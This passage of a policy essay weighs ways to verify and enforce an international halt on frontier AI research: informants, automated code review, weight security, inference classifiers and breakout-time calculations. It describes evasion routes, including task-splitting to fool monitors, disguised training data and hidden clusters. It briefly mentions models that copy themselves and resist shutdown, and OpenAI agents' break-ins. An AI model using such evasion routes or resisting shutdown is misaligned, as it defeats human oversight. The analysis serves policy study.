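Informants also need a way to reach the inspectors, and Baker and colleagues warn that a government might block or alter their messages. One remedy is for every employee to visit the inspectors for the same length of time, so that nobody can tell who reported something. They consider this impractical for companies with around 100,000 employees, but meeting each of 5,000 frontier researchers for an hour a year would take fewer than three full-time interviewers. These meetings would miss people in a secret program, because they wouldn't be on the list of researchers.

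The draft also lets the United States and China interview researchers, and a researcher's home country may supervise the interview to prevent misconduct. Supervision protects researchers from foreign interrogators, but it also makes it hard for them to tell an inspector about a secret program run by their government, because an official from that government is in the room.

If each member of a team has a 2% chance per year of reporting the project, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* people reports it in a given year is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. That is nearly 100% for a team of 500 but only about 15% for a team of eight. Real teams would choose loyal members, who would watch each other, so these figures are probably too high. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then ran a secret weapons program with tens of thousands of staff. Western governments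 learned its true scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

Intelligence agencies could look for chip rentals, unusual hiring, and researchers who leave their jobs without an obvious new one. Scher thinks AI research would be harder to find than past weapons programs, since only its chips and data centers have much physical footprint. His source for these methods is a 2004 British review of intelligence on weapons of mass destruction. The review covers false accusations as well as discoveries, since it also examined why agencies had wrongly expected to find such weapons in Iraq.

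Scher's precedent for international searches is the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. It lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which can't refuse. But he notes that no government has used this right. The convention shows that governments will agree to such inspections in a treaty, but we don't know how one would go.

The chemical precedent also fits research poorly. Under the MIRI draft, a country has 24 hours to let inspectors in, and during that time officials can watch the site and search anyone who leaves. The operators of a chemical plant would struggle to remove its equipment and residues in a day, but a researcher can erase a drive in minutes. The convention also gives inspectors the right to interview staff, which is probably more useful here because people remember what they worked on.

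### Watching the known companies

Companies with the relevant skills would have to declare themselves and accept monitoring. In Scher's proposal for **automated code review**, an AI system reads all the companies' code, and perhaps their experiment logs and research documents. It reports only possible violations to inspectors, so foreign officials wouldn't see trade secrets. It might flag a new rule for updating a model's weights.

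Developers already use AI tools to look for bugs and security flaws in code, and some of these tools could be adapted to detect research on better algorithms. Proving to inspectors that every piece of code was reviewed is harder. The reviewing system also has to detect this research reliably, resist attempts to trick it, and not sabotage the verification. False alarms could also be a burden. If a company made 10,000 code changes a day and the system wrongly flagged 1% of them, people would have to investigate 100 false alarms every day.

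Full-time auditors inside the company could investigate these alarms. Scher cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent, since it has stationed resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. This is good evidence that companies can operate with government inspectors permanently on site, but much weaker evidence that AI auditors would detect banned research. A reactor inspector checks a known machine against written safety rules, and the owner wants to keep it running safely. An AI auditor would have to recognize an unfamiliar idea in work that may look like ordinary engineering, possibly at a company whose government is helping to hide it.

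Companies could also register their research plans in advance. This would mainly prevent accidental violations, but it would also make it harder to claim that a deliberate violation was an accident. It would also take little effort to have at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that no banned research is going on. Scher expects these statements to fail against a highly competent cheater.

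None of these measures covers what an employee does at home. Scher suggests that high-risk researchers could work in secured rooms without personal devices, like people who handle classified information. This would make it harder to take code home, but the researchers would still remember their ideas.

### Checking the methods used on registered clusters

A secret research team might eventually want to use its discovery on more chips than it can hide. Scher would therefore require developers to submit the training code they use on monitored clusters, and inspectors would check it for methods that weren't already known. With the MIRI draft's list of approved methods, inspectors wouldn't have to prove where a new method came from.

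This seems like one of the best ideas in the catalog, because inspectors can check machines whose location they already know instead of searching for people with ideas. However, it depends on registering almost all large clusters and confirming what they are running. It also doesn't address a method that somebody both discovers and uses on hidden chips.

Inspectors could also look for banned experiments, or for people using AI models to plan them. But small experiments look much like permitted work, and users can disguise their requests. Because the research needs relatively few chips, Scher thinks monitoring would have to cover nearly all the relevant clusters to give much confidence that it has stopped.

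### Keeping methods and models from spreading

The last group of mechanisms is meant to keep violators from getting a head start. Companies would protect their training methods and data, and governments would try to prevent anyone from developing or spreading models that can do AI research. One proposal would limit programming material to 5% of a model's training data and set a maximum score on tests of AI research ability. Nobody can yet reliably determine the most a model can do, so a score below the maximum would be weak evidence that a model can't do AI research.

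Secrecy has partly worked before. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) recounts that physicists began withholding papers on nuclear fission before the US government required it. One unpublished result showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got a similar measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, but never obtained enough of it. However, the basic science of fission was already public by then, as the transformer is now.

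Companies' security probably wouldn't stop a capable government from stealing their secret methods. Scher expects secrecy to delay a covert project at first, but to give no assurance later that the project hasn't caught up.

Secrecy can also conflict with other plans for slowing AI. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes an essay by six authors, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who worked on *AI 2027*. They propose slowing research so that superintelligence arrives over many years, forcing laboratories to be more transparent, and spreading power among more companies and countries. If that transparency included training methods, more people would know how to break a ban. Companies could instead report their research to inspectors in confidence, but that wouldn't inform the public.

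### Whether secrecy law is a good precedent

Supporters of research restrictions often cite the US Atomic Energy Act. Since 1946, it has made information about designing nuclear weapons secret by default, even when a private citizen comes up with it. People call this the "born secret" rule.

The US rule that information about nuclear weapons design is secret from the moment it is created has hardly been tested in court. In 1979, the government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. A federal judge blocked publication, but a newspaper then printed a letter with much the same information and the government dropped the case. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the rule is valid.

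Mark and Scher think classifying AI research would count as a prior restraint, meaning the government stops speech before anyone publishes it. American courts presume prior restraints are unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage, and it had much better evidence of that for hydrogen bombs than it has for superintelligence. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 are evidence of real harm, but a judge would still want to know how a particular paper would lead to something far worse.

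This problem may also apply to computer code. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish his encryption program, and the courts sided with him. The case isn't binding nationwide, but Mark and Scher still expect the First Amendment to protect training algorithms, which people write and discuss, though probably not model weights.

A licensing system with clear standards, quick decisions and a right to go to court would be easier to defend than a flat ban. The MIRI draft's restrictions on "controlled" research therefore look legally safer in the United States than its ban on "prohibited" research, although the prohibited category matters most to a lasting halt.

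### Following one method from a hidden cluster to a registered one

Suppose a government puts eight researchers in an ordinary office with 16 H100s, the most that the MIRI draft lets anyone keep unregistered. At 40% utilization, an experiment of 10²¹ FLOP takes about 44 hours, so they can run about 200 a year. Each experiment is far below the reporting threshold. After two years, they find a method that cuts the computation needed for training tenfold.

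Monitoring registered chips would not reveal this. The team could still be caught through an informant, an intercepted message, or a foreign agency that notices the absence of eight good researchers. At the 2% reporting rate assumed above, the chance that at least one member informs on the team within two years is about 28%.

They now want to train a model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP. It would perform like a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by ordinary methods, which is five times the legal ceiling. Training would take two and a half years on their own chips, or a day and a half on a registered cluster of 10,000 H100s.

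If the team submits its real code, American and Chinese inspectors should notice that the method isn't on the approved list. If it submits false code, the inspectors have to discover that the cluster is running something else, which they could do by rerunning parts of the job on a trusted cluster, assuming the technical problems with reruns have been solved. The team is probably most likely to get caught here.

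But the discovery might not look like a new method. For example, the team could improve the balance between model size and training data by changing only a few numbers in approved code, so an approved list would have to restrict settings as well as methods. The team could also train a small model on its hidden chips and have it write training data for the registered run, which could then use ordinary code. Scher acknowledges that improved data is hard to detect, and the techniques for proving which data went into a model aren't ready for use.

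Inspectors can also look for signs of banned research after a model is trained. If it does as well on tests as models trained with ten times the computation, they should ask why. But the gap in efficiency between developers can already be larger than that, so a tenfold gain doesn't prove that anyone broke the rules. And if the government has a large hidden cluster, the team can train the model there instead of on the registered one. Scher considers such secret data centers the most difficult challenge for the scheme.

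### Where to draw the line

Scher deliberately leaves open which research to ban. This makes his catalog useful for many agreements, but nobody can say yet how well the mechanisms would work, because compliance is much easier to check under some definitions of banned research than others.

FlashAttention illustrates the difficulty because it makes both permitted services and training more efficient. The earlier treaty text on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website restricts any improvement to frontier methods that makes developing, deploying or using AI more efficient, which would clearly include FlashAttention. The later draft restricts only methods that would "significantly" raise capabilities or "dramatically" reduce computation. This allows more of the harmless research, but people could argue for months about what those words mean.

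Researchers also can't always predict what their work will lead to. Someone trying to improve medical image analysis might find a better way to train every kind of model. The draft would have governments set up secure channels for reporting accidental discoveries, but a researcher who expects an official to take over the project might keep quiet or avoid the subject.

A broad rule, such as a ban on all new training methods, would be easier to verify than one that depends on predicting a method's effects, but it would also stop much more of the useful work. Governments would probably have to accept some of that loss, at least on large clusters, if they wanted other countries to trust their inspections. For small experiments, where verification is weak either way, a broad ban would mostly burden the people who obey it.

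### Surveillance and repression

Some of these measures would give governments a lot of power over people who haven't done anything wrong. The MIRI draft allows officials to monitor the employment of anyone who used to do restricted research or now works in a neighboring field. The earlier version also covered their "whereabouts". Scher's catalog also includes polygraphs and sting operations, although studies haven't shown that polygraphs are reliable for screening. He warns that governments could misuse his mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

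Scher and colleagues reply that racing to superintelligence carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule, because between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They would limit abuse of the enforcement powers by keeping them narrow, sharing control among countries, and being open about how governments use these powers. They also point out that the United States already inspects nuclear plants, controls exports, and conducts extensive surveillance.

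That reply is strong if the only alternative is an unrestrained race and superintelligence is close, but it's weaker as a defense of any particular measure. Tracking where thousands of researchers go may add little to a program that already has whistleblowers, auditors and checks on large clusters, and a government could easily use the same system against its critics. Whistleblower channels carry much less of this risk, so it makes sense to build them first and require a stronger justification for location tracking, polygraphs or searches of private homes.

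### Whether the research would move elsewhere

Critics also argue that a ban would only change who does the research. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* predicts that if the West banned it, China would press ahead, while criminal groups and countries such as North Korea might work on it in secret.

This is a serious objection to a ban by Western countries alone. The MIRI draft would start with the United States and China together, so it wouldn't simply leave the research to China. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, accepts that some countries might go ahead and argues that monitoring and enforcement could make this difficult and costly. That seems right for a criminal group, which would need both rare skills and a lot of chips to do frontier research with current methods. It's less convincing for a capable state,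 which could recruit the people and hide a moderate number of chips.

China's participation in the agreement creates a different difficulty. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that the treaty proposed in *A Narrow Path* would probably struggle there because it makes unrealistic assumptions about one-party government. The MIRI draft has a similar weakness because it relies on each country's own agency to find and punish banned research. In a one-party state, that agency would answer to the same leaders who could order a secret program. Other governments would have to judge compliance mainly from their own intelligence, foreign interviews, and whatever informants could get out of the country.

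## If a dangerous model has already been trained

Most ways of verifying a research ban depend on watching people, because frontier research still takes rare human skills. Scher notes that if an AI system could do the research, a secret project would no longer need experts, only computation.

A model that has already been trained could defeat a pause even if it couldn't harm anyone directly. *The Closing Window* therefore counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe itself, if it could substantially help to develop a model that could, or if someone could modify it to do either.

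### Sixteen chips instead of 100,000

A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but its owner can run a copy on a few. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough for those weights and some working memory. The MIRI draft lets anyone keep 16 H100s unregistered. The installed stock of 15 million H100-equivalents could carry out about 150 reference training runs at once, but it could be split into more than 900,000 groups of 16. A rule against running a dangerous model therefore has to cover thousands of times as many possible clusters as a rule against training one.

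A small cluster could run a lot of automated researchers. Speeds depend heavily on the model, but if 16 H100s generate 10,000 tokens a second, they could run 200 agents at 50 tokens a second each. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* At the same ratio, those agents would need 2,400 H100s, about 0.2% of the computing power that Anthropic used at the end of 2025.

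Few people would be able to report such a project. If each person has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, as assumed earlier, the chance that at least one does so within a year falls from about 15% for a team of eight to 4% for two people supervising AI agents.

The agents would still need chips for experiments. An experiment of 10²¹ FLOP would occupy all 16 chips for 44 hours, and no agents could run during that time. *The Closing Window* says research-capable models could drive rapid algorithmic progress through inference alone. This is most plausible for the quarter of improvements in Barnett's catalog that took almost no computation to develop, and for better training data, which a model can write. If testing an idea takes large experiments, a hidden group of agents would run short of chips just as a hidden group of people would.

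### Securing the weights

Governments would first want to keep the weights in as few places as possible. Sending a terabyte of weights over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 13 minutes, but it takes nearly four months if the operator caps outgoing traffic at 100 kilobytes per second. The operator sets the cap in the network equipment, so it works with chips already installed.

A low cap on outgoing data would suit a model that only a few people use. But a site with 100,000 chips that served text at Google's 2025 rate would send out about 25 megabytes per second, which is fast enough to send out the model's weights in 11 hours. Inspectors would then have to check that the outgoing text was the model's answers, and also search people for drives.

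Scher and Thiergart suggest that a site holding another party's secrets could use resident staff who have little contact with the outside world. This depends more on political will than on new technology, which helps because they doubt that rivals could come to trust existing chips to keep secrets.

Barnett and colleagues give weight security the middle grade for readiness. They also list making models run only on particular hardware, which would make stolen weights much less useful, but nobody has a working prototype. As with secret training methods, company security probably wouldn't stop a capable state from stealing the weights. These measures also don't restrain the developer, who already has the weights.

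### Letting chips run only approved models

Regulators could also restrict which models monitored chips may run. They could ban particular models, allow any model below a certain size, or approve a list and ban everything else. Scher leans toward an approved list, because nobody can reliably show that a model is unable to do AI research. A ban on particular models would also be easy to evade, because a little extra training changes the weights so that the file no longer matches the banned one.

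Regulators would have to decide which models to approve. Developers could leave AI research out of the training data, try to remove that knowledge after training, or train the model to refuse to help with AI research. Testers could check whether the model can still do it. Scher thinks all of these methods currently have serious weaknesses, though they may still help. The safest candidates are probably older models that people have used for years.

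The main difficulty with installed chips is confirming which model they are running. Ideally, each chip would report a fingerprint of the weights in its memory. That is hard to arrange while chipmakers and AI companies keep their hardware and software secret, and a rival would have to trust the report. Until then, inspectors would have to rerun samples of declared work and wipe memory, and both methods still need development. The closest precedent is the software meant to stop people from copying films and music, which Scher notes has a poor record.

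OpenAI's experience in August 2026 suggests how chip owners would respond to a rule about a single model. After early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI allowed work on it only in higher-security environments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, in the reinforcement learning it analyzed, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week. About 85% of the freed capacity went to other models. If regulators ban only particular models, owners will probably move to the most capable one that is still legal, which is a problem if that model is also dangerous.

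### Screening inference for banned research

If people are allowed to keep using a research-capable model, someone has to check what they use it for. Scher proposes classifiers, which are programs that scan prompts, answers and the model's tool use for AI research. These classifiers can run on existing chips.

AI companies already screen for other things at a large scale. Anthropic says that a monitor checks every action by its internal agents before it takes effect. In August, the monitor analyzed more than a billion decisions and blocked roughly 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people look at about 50 of them. These are Anthropic's own figures, and they show only that the volume is manageable, not that a monitor can tell AI research from ordinary programming. Anthropic's monitor doesn't have to make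 that distinction, because the company's agents are supposed to do AI research.

Users could disguise AI research by splitting it into small tasks, because code that speeds up a matrix calculation might be for a weather model or for training a language model. Scher expects companies to have little trouble adding AI research to the uses they already screen for, but he thinks it would be much harder to prove to outside inspectors that all inference had gone through the screening classifier.

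Scher also argues that monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring researchers. That seems right for agents working inside a company, but less convincing for a public chatbot, because the prompts are private messages from people.

A developer can also train its model to refuse to help with AI research. Barnett and colleagues see no technical obstacle to writing this refusal into the rules a developer sets for its model's behavior. But anyone with the weights could try to train the refusal away, and nobody yet knows how to make a model that resists this.

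### Watching the developer

*The Closing Window* recommends that the creation of a dangerous model trigger, at a minimum, monitoring of the developer's inference and continued surveillance for leaks. Auditors would need records of which jobs ran on which machines and a legal right to see them, but they wouldn't need new chips.

Governments would also have to know that the model exists. Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 that it hadn't released by early November, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes them as better than anything the public has seen. (RSI means recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) A government that tested only released products would have missed all three.

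Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organizations work inside the company, and its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* promises them access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. The commitment is voluntary, and access alone doesn't inform the public. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. The second reason would also apply to government inspectors if they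 couldn't keep what they learned confidential.

### Why nobody can prove that a model is gone

An honest developer could delete the model instead of guarding it forever, but it couldn't prove to a rival that it had done so.

Training spreads copies of the weights over many chips, and developers save many intermediate versions in case something goes wrong. Inspectors could watch the owner erase every drive on a list, but they couldn't know whether the list was complete, because a terabyte of weights fits on a pocket-sized drive. They can't rely on counting files the way they can rely on counting chips, because files can be copied and an H100 can't.

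Tamper-proof logs from the first day of training would help show that a developer had deleted its model, but they wouldn't prove it. Someone with access to the machines might reconstruct the weights from physical signals such as power use, and *The Closing Window* points out that this would be much easier for the developer than for an outsider. The paper calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. A rival also has good reason to suspect that the developer kept a secret copy, since a copy would be most valuable if everyone else had deleted theirs.

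Inspectors could still establish the weaker claim that the chips they know about aren't running the model. A hidden copy is harmless until someone finds chips to run it on, so even after a supposed deletion, governments would have to find and monitor very small clusters.

### If the weights become public

When a company offers a model only through its own servers, it can withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026. A company that publishes the weights loses this option. Anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the model, remove its refusals and pass it on.

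If the company shares the weights with only a few partners, authorities might be able to stop the weights from spreading further, though they couldn't verify that nobody had made another copy. After a public release, *The Closing Window* says it could become effectively impossible to stop people from using a model that fits on an unmonitored cluster. Governments could lower the 16-chip limit to eight, but if the weights used 8 bits each, storing them at 4 bits would halve the file size and let the model fit on eight H100s. Smaller versions might run on home computers, and Barnett and colleagues give controls on consumer hardware their lowest readiness grade.

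A model that could copy itself to new servers and resist shutdown would be even harder to contain. *The Closing Window* cites a RAND report that considers disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses or shutting down the global internet, and warns that even these measures might not work.

Preventing the release is much easier. Barnett and colleagues see no technical hurdles to limiting the release of open weights, and most developers of dangerous models would probably obey a law against it. But outside researchers would lose the chance to study and adapt those models freely.

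### How much AI research AI systems already do

Anthropic says that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" is the second-highest level on Epoch AI's scale, and means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic found no work at the highest level, where no person takes part. Anthropic built the measure from its own Slack messages and other internal documents.

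OpenAI says it now has an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim is also self-reported. By mid-August, agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday in OpenAI's research organization. But people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and very little of the agents' output was high-level planning.

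These figures measure how much work AI systems do, not how much faster research goes. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. But Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. Either the employees overestimated the effect or other parts of the research process are slowing progress.

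METR's estimate of a doubling is independent but depends on Anthropic's data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the tests, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. It also cautions that the speedup may apply only to well-specified tasks that software can grade, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani).

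Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI assistance that doubles the pace of progress. In August, Anthropic said its models hadn't reached it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On November 10, Anthropic announced in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) explains that Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build. Anthropic still doesn't think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, meets the threshold.

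But people still do essential parts of the work. The Indian Express reports that human researchers remain in control at Anthropic and that much of the acceleration comes from their use of AI models as research assistants. METR, though, sees signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger role. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue. According to McCandlish's summary of METR's findings, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

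Even without full automation, a doubled pace would matter for a training limit. In Ho and colleagues' 2025 data, the best models improved by 0.55 points a year, about 0.25 of it from additional computation. Suppose the total doubles to 1.1 and computation still contributes 0.25. Better methods then contribute 0.85, and the computation needed for a given score falls by a factor of

exp(0.85 / 0.168) ≈ 160 per year

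If a dangerous model needed 1,000 times the legal limit, the limit would last about 1.4 years, compared with 3.9 years at the earlier rate of 6× a year. With METR's lower figure of 1.4 times, the limit would last 2.2 years. The calculation is rough, and small errors in the 0.168 change the result a lot. Anthropic also reached this pace with a huge number of chips for experiments and large training runs, which it wouldn't have under a halt.

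Current models probably couldn't run a secret research program without skilled people, but they could make a small team work much faster. Under *The Closing Window*'s broad definition of a dangerous model, Anthropic's best internal models may already qualify if their successors turn out to be dangerous.

### Acting before such models exist

The main argument for acting early is that governments can loosen a training limit that turns out to be too strict, but they can't verify that a dangerous model is gone or recall one that has leaked. *The Closing Window* rates both creating and releasing such a model as almost impossible to reverse. Companies also have strong reasons to build models that can do research, and the danger of these models is less obvious than that of a model that can design weapons.

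Nobody knows where the point of no return is. Developers can't reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and tests after training may miss some of them. *The Closing Window* concludes that governments should act before the evidence is clear.

The argument against early restraint is that it gives up real benefits on uncertain evidence. OpenAI argues that automated research could make advanced AI cheaper for everyone, help secure critical infrastructure, and help researchers work out how to keep AI systems under human control. If OpenAI is right about the last of these, stopping models that can do research would also stop some of the most useful safety work. Someone who believes the low end of METR's range could reasonably say that hardly anything has changed yet.

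This is a strong argument against an immediate halt on training, but a weaker one against the measures that *The Closing Window* proposes for now, such as tracking chips, requiring companies to report their models' abilities, and developing ways to monitor inference. These cost relatively little, and companies could keep training while governments put them in place. OpenAI itself acknowledges that it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. In Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026), Rachel Steratore, a researcher at RAND, says that now is the time to prepare.

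Waiting for a clearer signal could leave very little time. Anthropic said that it had reached its early warning threshold about three months after saying that it hadn't. The MIRI draft gives governments 120 days just to find and register the chips.

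## How fast a pause could be broken, and what would deter it

A pause that leaves AI chips in place is much easier to end than one that closes the chip factories. A country with a data center full of working chips only has to expel the inspectors and start training again, while a country cut off from the chip supply chain might need more than a decade to build its own. OpenAI resumed training its most capable models 11 days after it voluntarily paused.

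### Breakout time

In nuclear arms control, breakout time is how long a country would need to make enough fuel for a bomb once it broke its commitments. The 2015 deal with Iran aimed to keep this at a year or more, so that other governments would have time to notice and respond. It required Iran to take about two-thirds of its centrifuges out of use and give up nearly all its enriched uranium.

Breakout time is how long a party that abandons an AI pause would need to reach a dangerous capability. Leaving the chips installed is a bit like letting Iran keep all its centrifuges. AI poses a further problem because a model can help researchers train its successor, while enriched uranium can't help engineers design a better centrifuge.

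Suppose a state has an inspected site where 100,000 H100s serve customers, with the cables between servers removed. The state openly breaks the pause to start a training run as large as the reference run. Assume technicians need two weeks to reconnect the servers and other governments need a month to agree on sanctions.

| Day | The state that breaks the pause | Other governments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Expels the inspectors and turns off the cameras | **Detection:** they know at once that something is wrong |
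| 1–14 | Reconnects the servers and tests the network | Demand that the inspectors return |
| 14 | Starts training, and passes the MIRI ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP within seven hours | Can't confirm what the chips are computing |
| 30 | Has done 13% of the run | **First response:** they agree on sanctions |
| 90 | Has done 63% of the run | **Second response:** they decide whether to use force |
| 134 | Finishes the run and copies the weights elsewhere | Can no longer remove the model by destroying the site |

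Expelling the inspectors would alert other governments immediately, but they would be slow to respond. Even an attack on day 90 might not stop the training, because developers save copies of a model during training and the state could continue from one of them if it had chips elsewhere. A site with 1.1 million H100-equivalents, the planned size of Colossus 2, would finish training on day 25, before other governments had agreed on a response.

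A reference run takes 100,000 chips for 120 days, or 12 million chip-days, so in general:

breakout time in days = *s* + 12,000,000 × *w* / (*N* × *e*)

Here *s* is the number of days needed to restart, and *N* is the number of H100-equivalents. The remaining work, *w*, is the number of reference runs it would take to get from the best permitted model to a dangerous one, using the methods known when the pause began. *e* is how many times as efficient the state's methods have become since then. The table leaves out *s*.

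| H100-equivalents | *w*/*e* = 10 | *w*/*e* = 1 | *w*/*e* = 0.1 | *w*/*e* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 329 years | 33 years | 3.3 years | 120 days |
| 10,000 | 33 years | 3.3 years | 120 days | 12 days |
| 100,000 | 3.3 years | 120 days | 12 days | 29 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 120 days | 12 days | 29 hours | 3 hours |

A state could move a column to the right by using better methods or by starting from a permitted model that is already closer to the dangerous level. If methods improved threefold a year, it would move one column about every two years. It would also move one column if the permitted model needed only further post-training that took a tenth of a reference run to reach the dangerous level.

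These times cover only the computation for a model that the state already knows how to train. If the state still has to work out how, experiments will add time, perhaps a lot. But a permitted model close to the dangerous level can help with those experiments, so the last stretch of research may go faster than the earlier ones.

A careful violator would do the research first and expel the inspectors last, without giving the twelve months' notice that the MIRI draft requires. If its methods were a hundred times as efficient, it might not need to expel them at all. It could secretly divert 1% of the site, or 1,000 chips, and finish in 120 days, so the hard part would again be detecting the violation.

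### How long is long enough

One proposal, modelled on the Iran deal, is for an AI breakout time of two to three years. AI progress is hard to predict, so this is meant to leave governments at least a year even if the estimate is badly wrong.

This target is very hard to meet if the chips stay where they are. If a dangerous model is one reference run away, a state with more than about 16,000 usable H100-equivalents could build it within two years. China had around 2 million at the end of 2025, counting smuggled chips. If China could use them all, the model would have to be about 120 reference runs away for building it to take two years. For the United States, assuming it has 72% of a stock of 15 million, the model would have to be around 650 runs away.

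Even if building superintelligence took as much computation as all the world's AI chips could do in 120 days, the United States could do that much in under six months by commandeering every AI chip on its territory. China would need about two and a half years. These are extreme cases, since so many incompatible chips would be hard to pool. But they suggest that inspections alone can't provide a two-year breakout time unless superintelligence is a long way off.

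Governments could lengthen the time needed to break a pause by permitting only weaker models or fewer usable chips. The same proposal treats these limits as substitutes. It includes a guess that permitting GPT-6 might be about as safe as permitting a somewhat older model along with twice as many chips. If someone leaked a more efficient training method, the authority would tighten one limit or the other.

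The proposal would also destroy the weights of the strongest current models. But nobody can verify the deletion, and it wouldn't set anyone back further than the best open-weight models, which the proposal puts only six to eight months behind. Inspectors can confirm that chips have no power or no network connection, so cutting the number of usable chips looks more reliable.

### Sanctions and matching restarts

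Since a state with a large cluster could finish before most punishments took effect, threats have to work mainly by discouraging it from starting.

**Sanctions** are the mildest threat. They can stop a state from buying more chips and spare parts, but not from using the chips it already has. They are also slow. The toughest oil and banking sanctions on Iran began in 2012, three years before the nuclear deal. The prospect of years of isolation might still deter a small country that depends on trade from restarting, but a leader who expected superintelligence to bring decisive power might accept almost any economic cost.

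The United States and China would also have to sanction each other. Each can do the other a lot of economic harm, and their current trade truce runs only until January 10, 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

**A matching restart** is faster and more believable, because each side would still have its own chips. Suppose one state restarts 100,000 H100s and its rival responds on day 30 with 400,000. If both need two weeks to reconnect their chips, the rival finishes training on day 74 and the violator on day 134. A state that expected this response would have little to gain from breaking the pause.

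Threatening to match a breach works only for the side with more chips. On the figures above, the United States has more than five times as much AI computing power as China, so China's threat would be much weaker than America's. China would probably want some other protection before it signed.

The bigger objection is that carrying out the threat ends the pause. Both countries would be racing again, probably with less caution than before. If each kept its chips ready for a quick restart, a broken camera or a false alarm might set off the race again.

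### Sabotage and force

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that states could deter each other by threatening to sabotage any bid for AI dominance. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A rival might start with spying and cyberattacks, then physically attack data centers. The MIRI draft also allows cyber and military attacks as a last resort.

Large data centers are easy targets because they are visible from space and their chips can't run without power and cooling. Destroying the chips would also lengthen breakout time permanently, which neither sanctions nor a matching restart would do.

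However, a government can only attack what it can find, and a building that houses 1,000 chips looks much like any other from outside. Sabotage may also only delay a program. The Stuxnet software wrecked around 1,000 Iranian centrifuges in about 2010, but Iran went on enriching uranium. An AI developer can copy its weights to another site before an attack and recover from there, which Iran couldn't do with its centrifuges. And the most likely violators with large clusters are nuclear powers. An American strike on a Chinese data center, or the reverse, could start the kind of war the agreement was supposed to make less likely.

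*The Closing Window* acknowledges that leaders might be unwilling to commit to using force, which would weaken deterrence. Barnett answers that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably be worried enough to enforce the rules on others. That is plausible when they sign the agreement but less convincing ten years later, when other people may be in office and the evidence of danger may still be in dispute.

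### Spreading the chips or sharing custody

Governments could instead make a quick restart physically difficult. Spreading the chips over many countries would not achieve this on its own. Dividing 15 million H100-equivalents equally among 195 countries would still leave each with about 77,000, enough for a reference run in 156 days. It would also create far more sites to inspect, whereas the MIRI draft is meant to reduce their number.

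Joint custody looks more promising. Both sides could hold keys to the breakers, or each could store the other's network switches and power supplies. If replacement parts took six months to get, a site with a million chips would have a breakout time of a little over six months instead of 12 days. Inspectors could set this up with existing chips.

The country hosting the chips could still seize them and break the locks, so most of the protection comes from storing parts abroad. That protection works only if the country has no replacements, and a government planning a breach could stockpile switches in advance. Companies would lose money on any chips that needed the missing parts to serve customers. A rival that holds essential parts of a country's data centers can also use them as leverage in an unrelated dispute.

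None of these threats seems sufficient by itself against the United States or China. Joint custody makes the others more useful because a restart would then take months, which leaves more time for sanctions and negotiations that also take months.

### Which losses governments could reverse

*The Closing Window* lists weak deterrence among 15 developments that could cause governments to lose the ability to restrain AI. Barnett sorts them into four groups and rates how hard each would be to undo.

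| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
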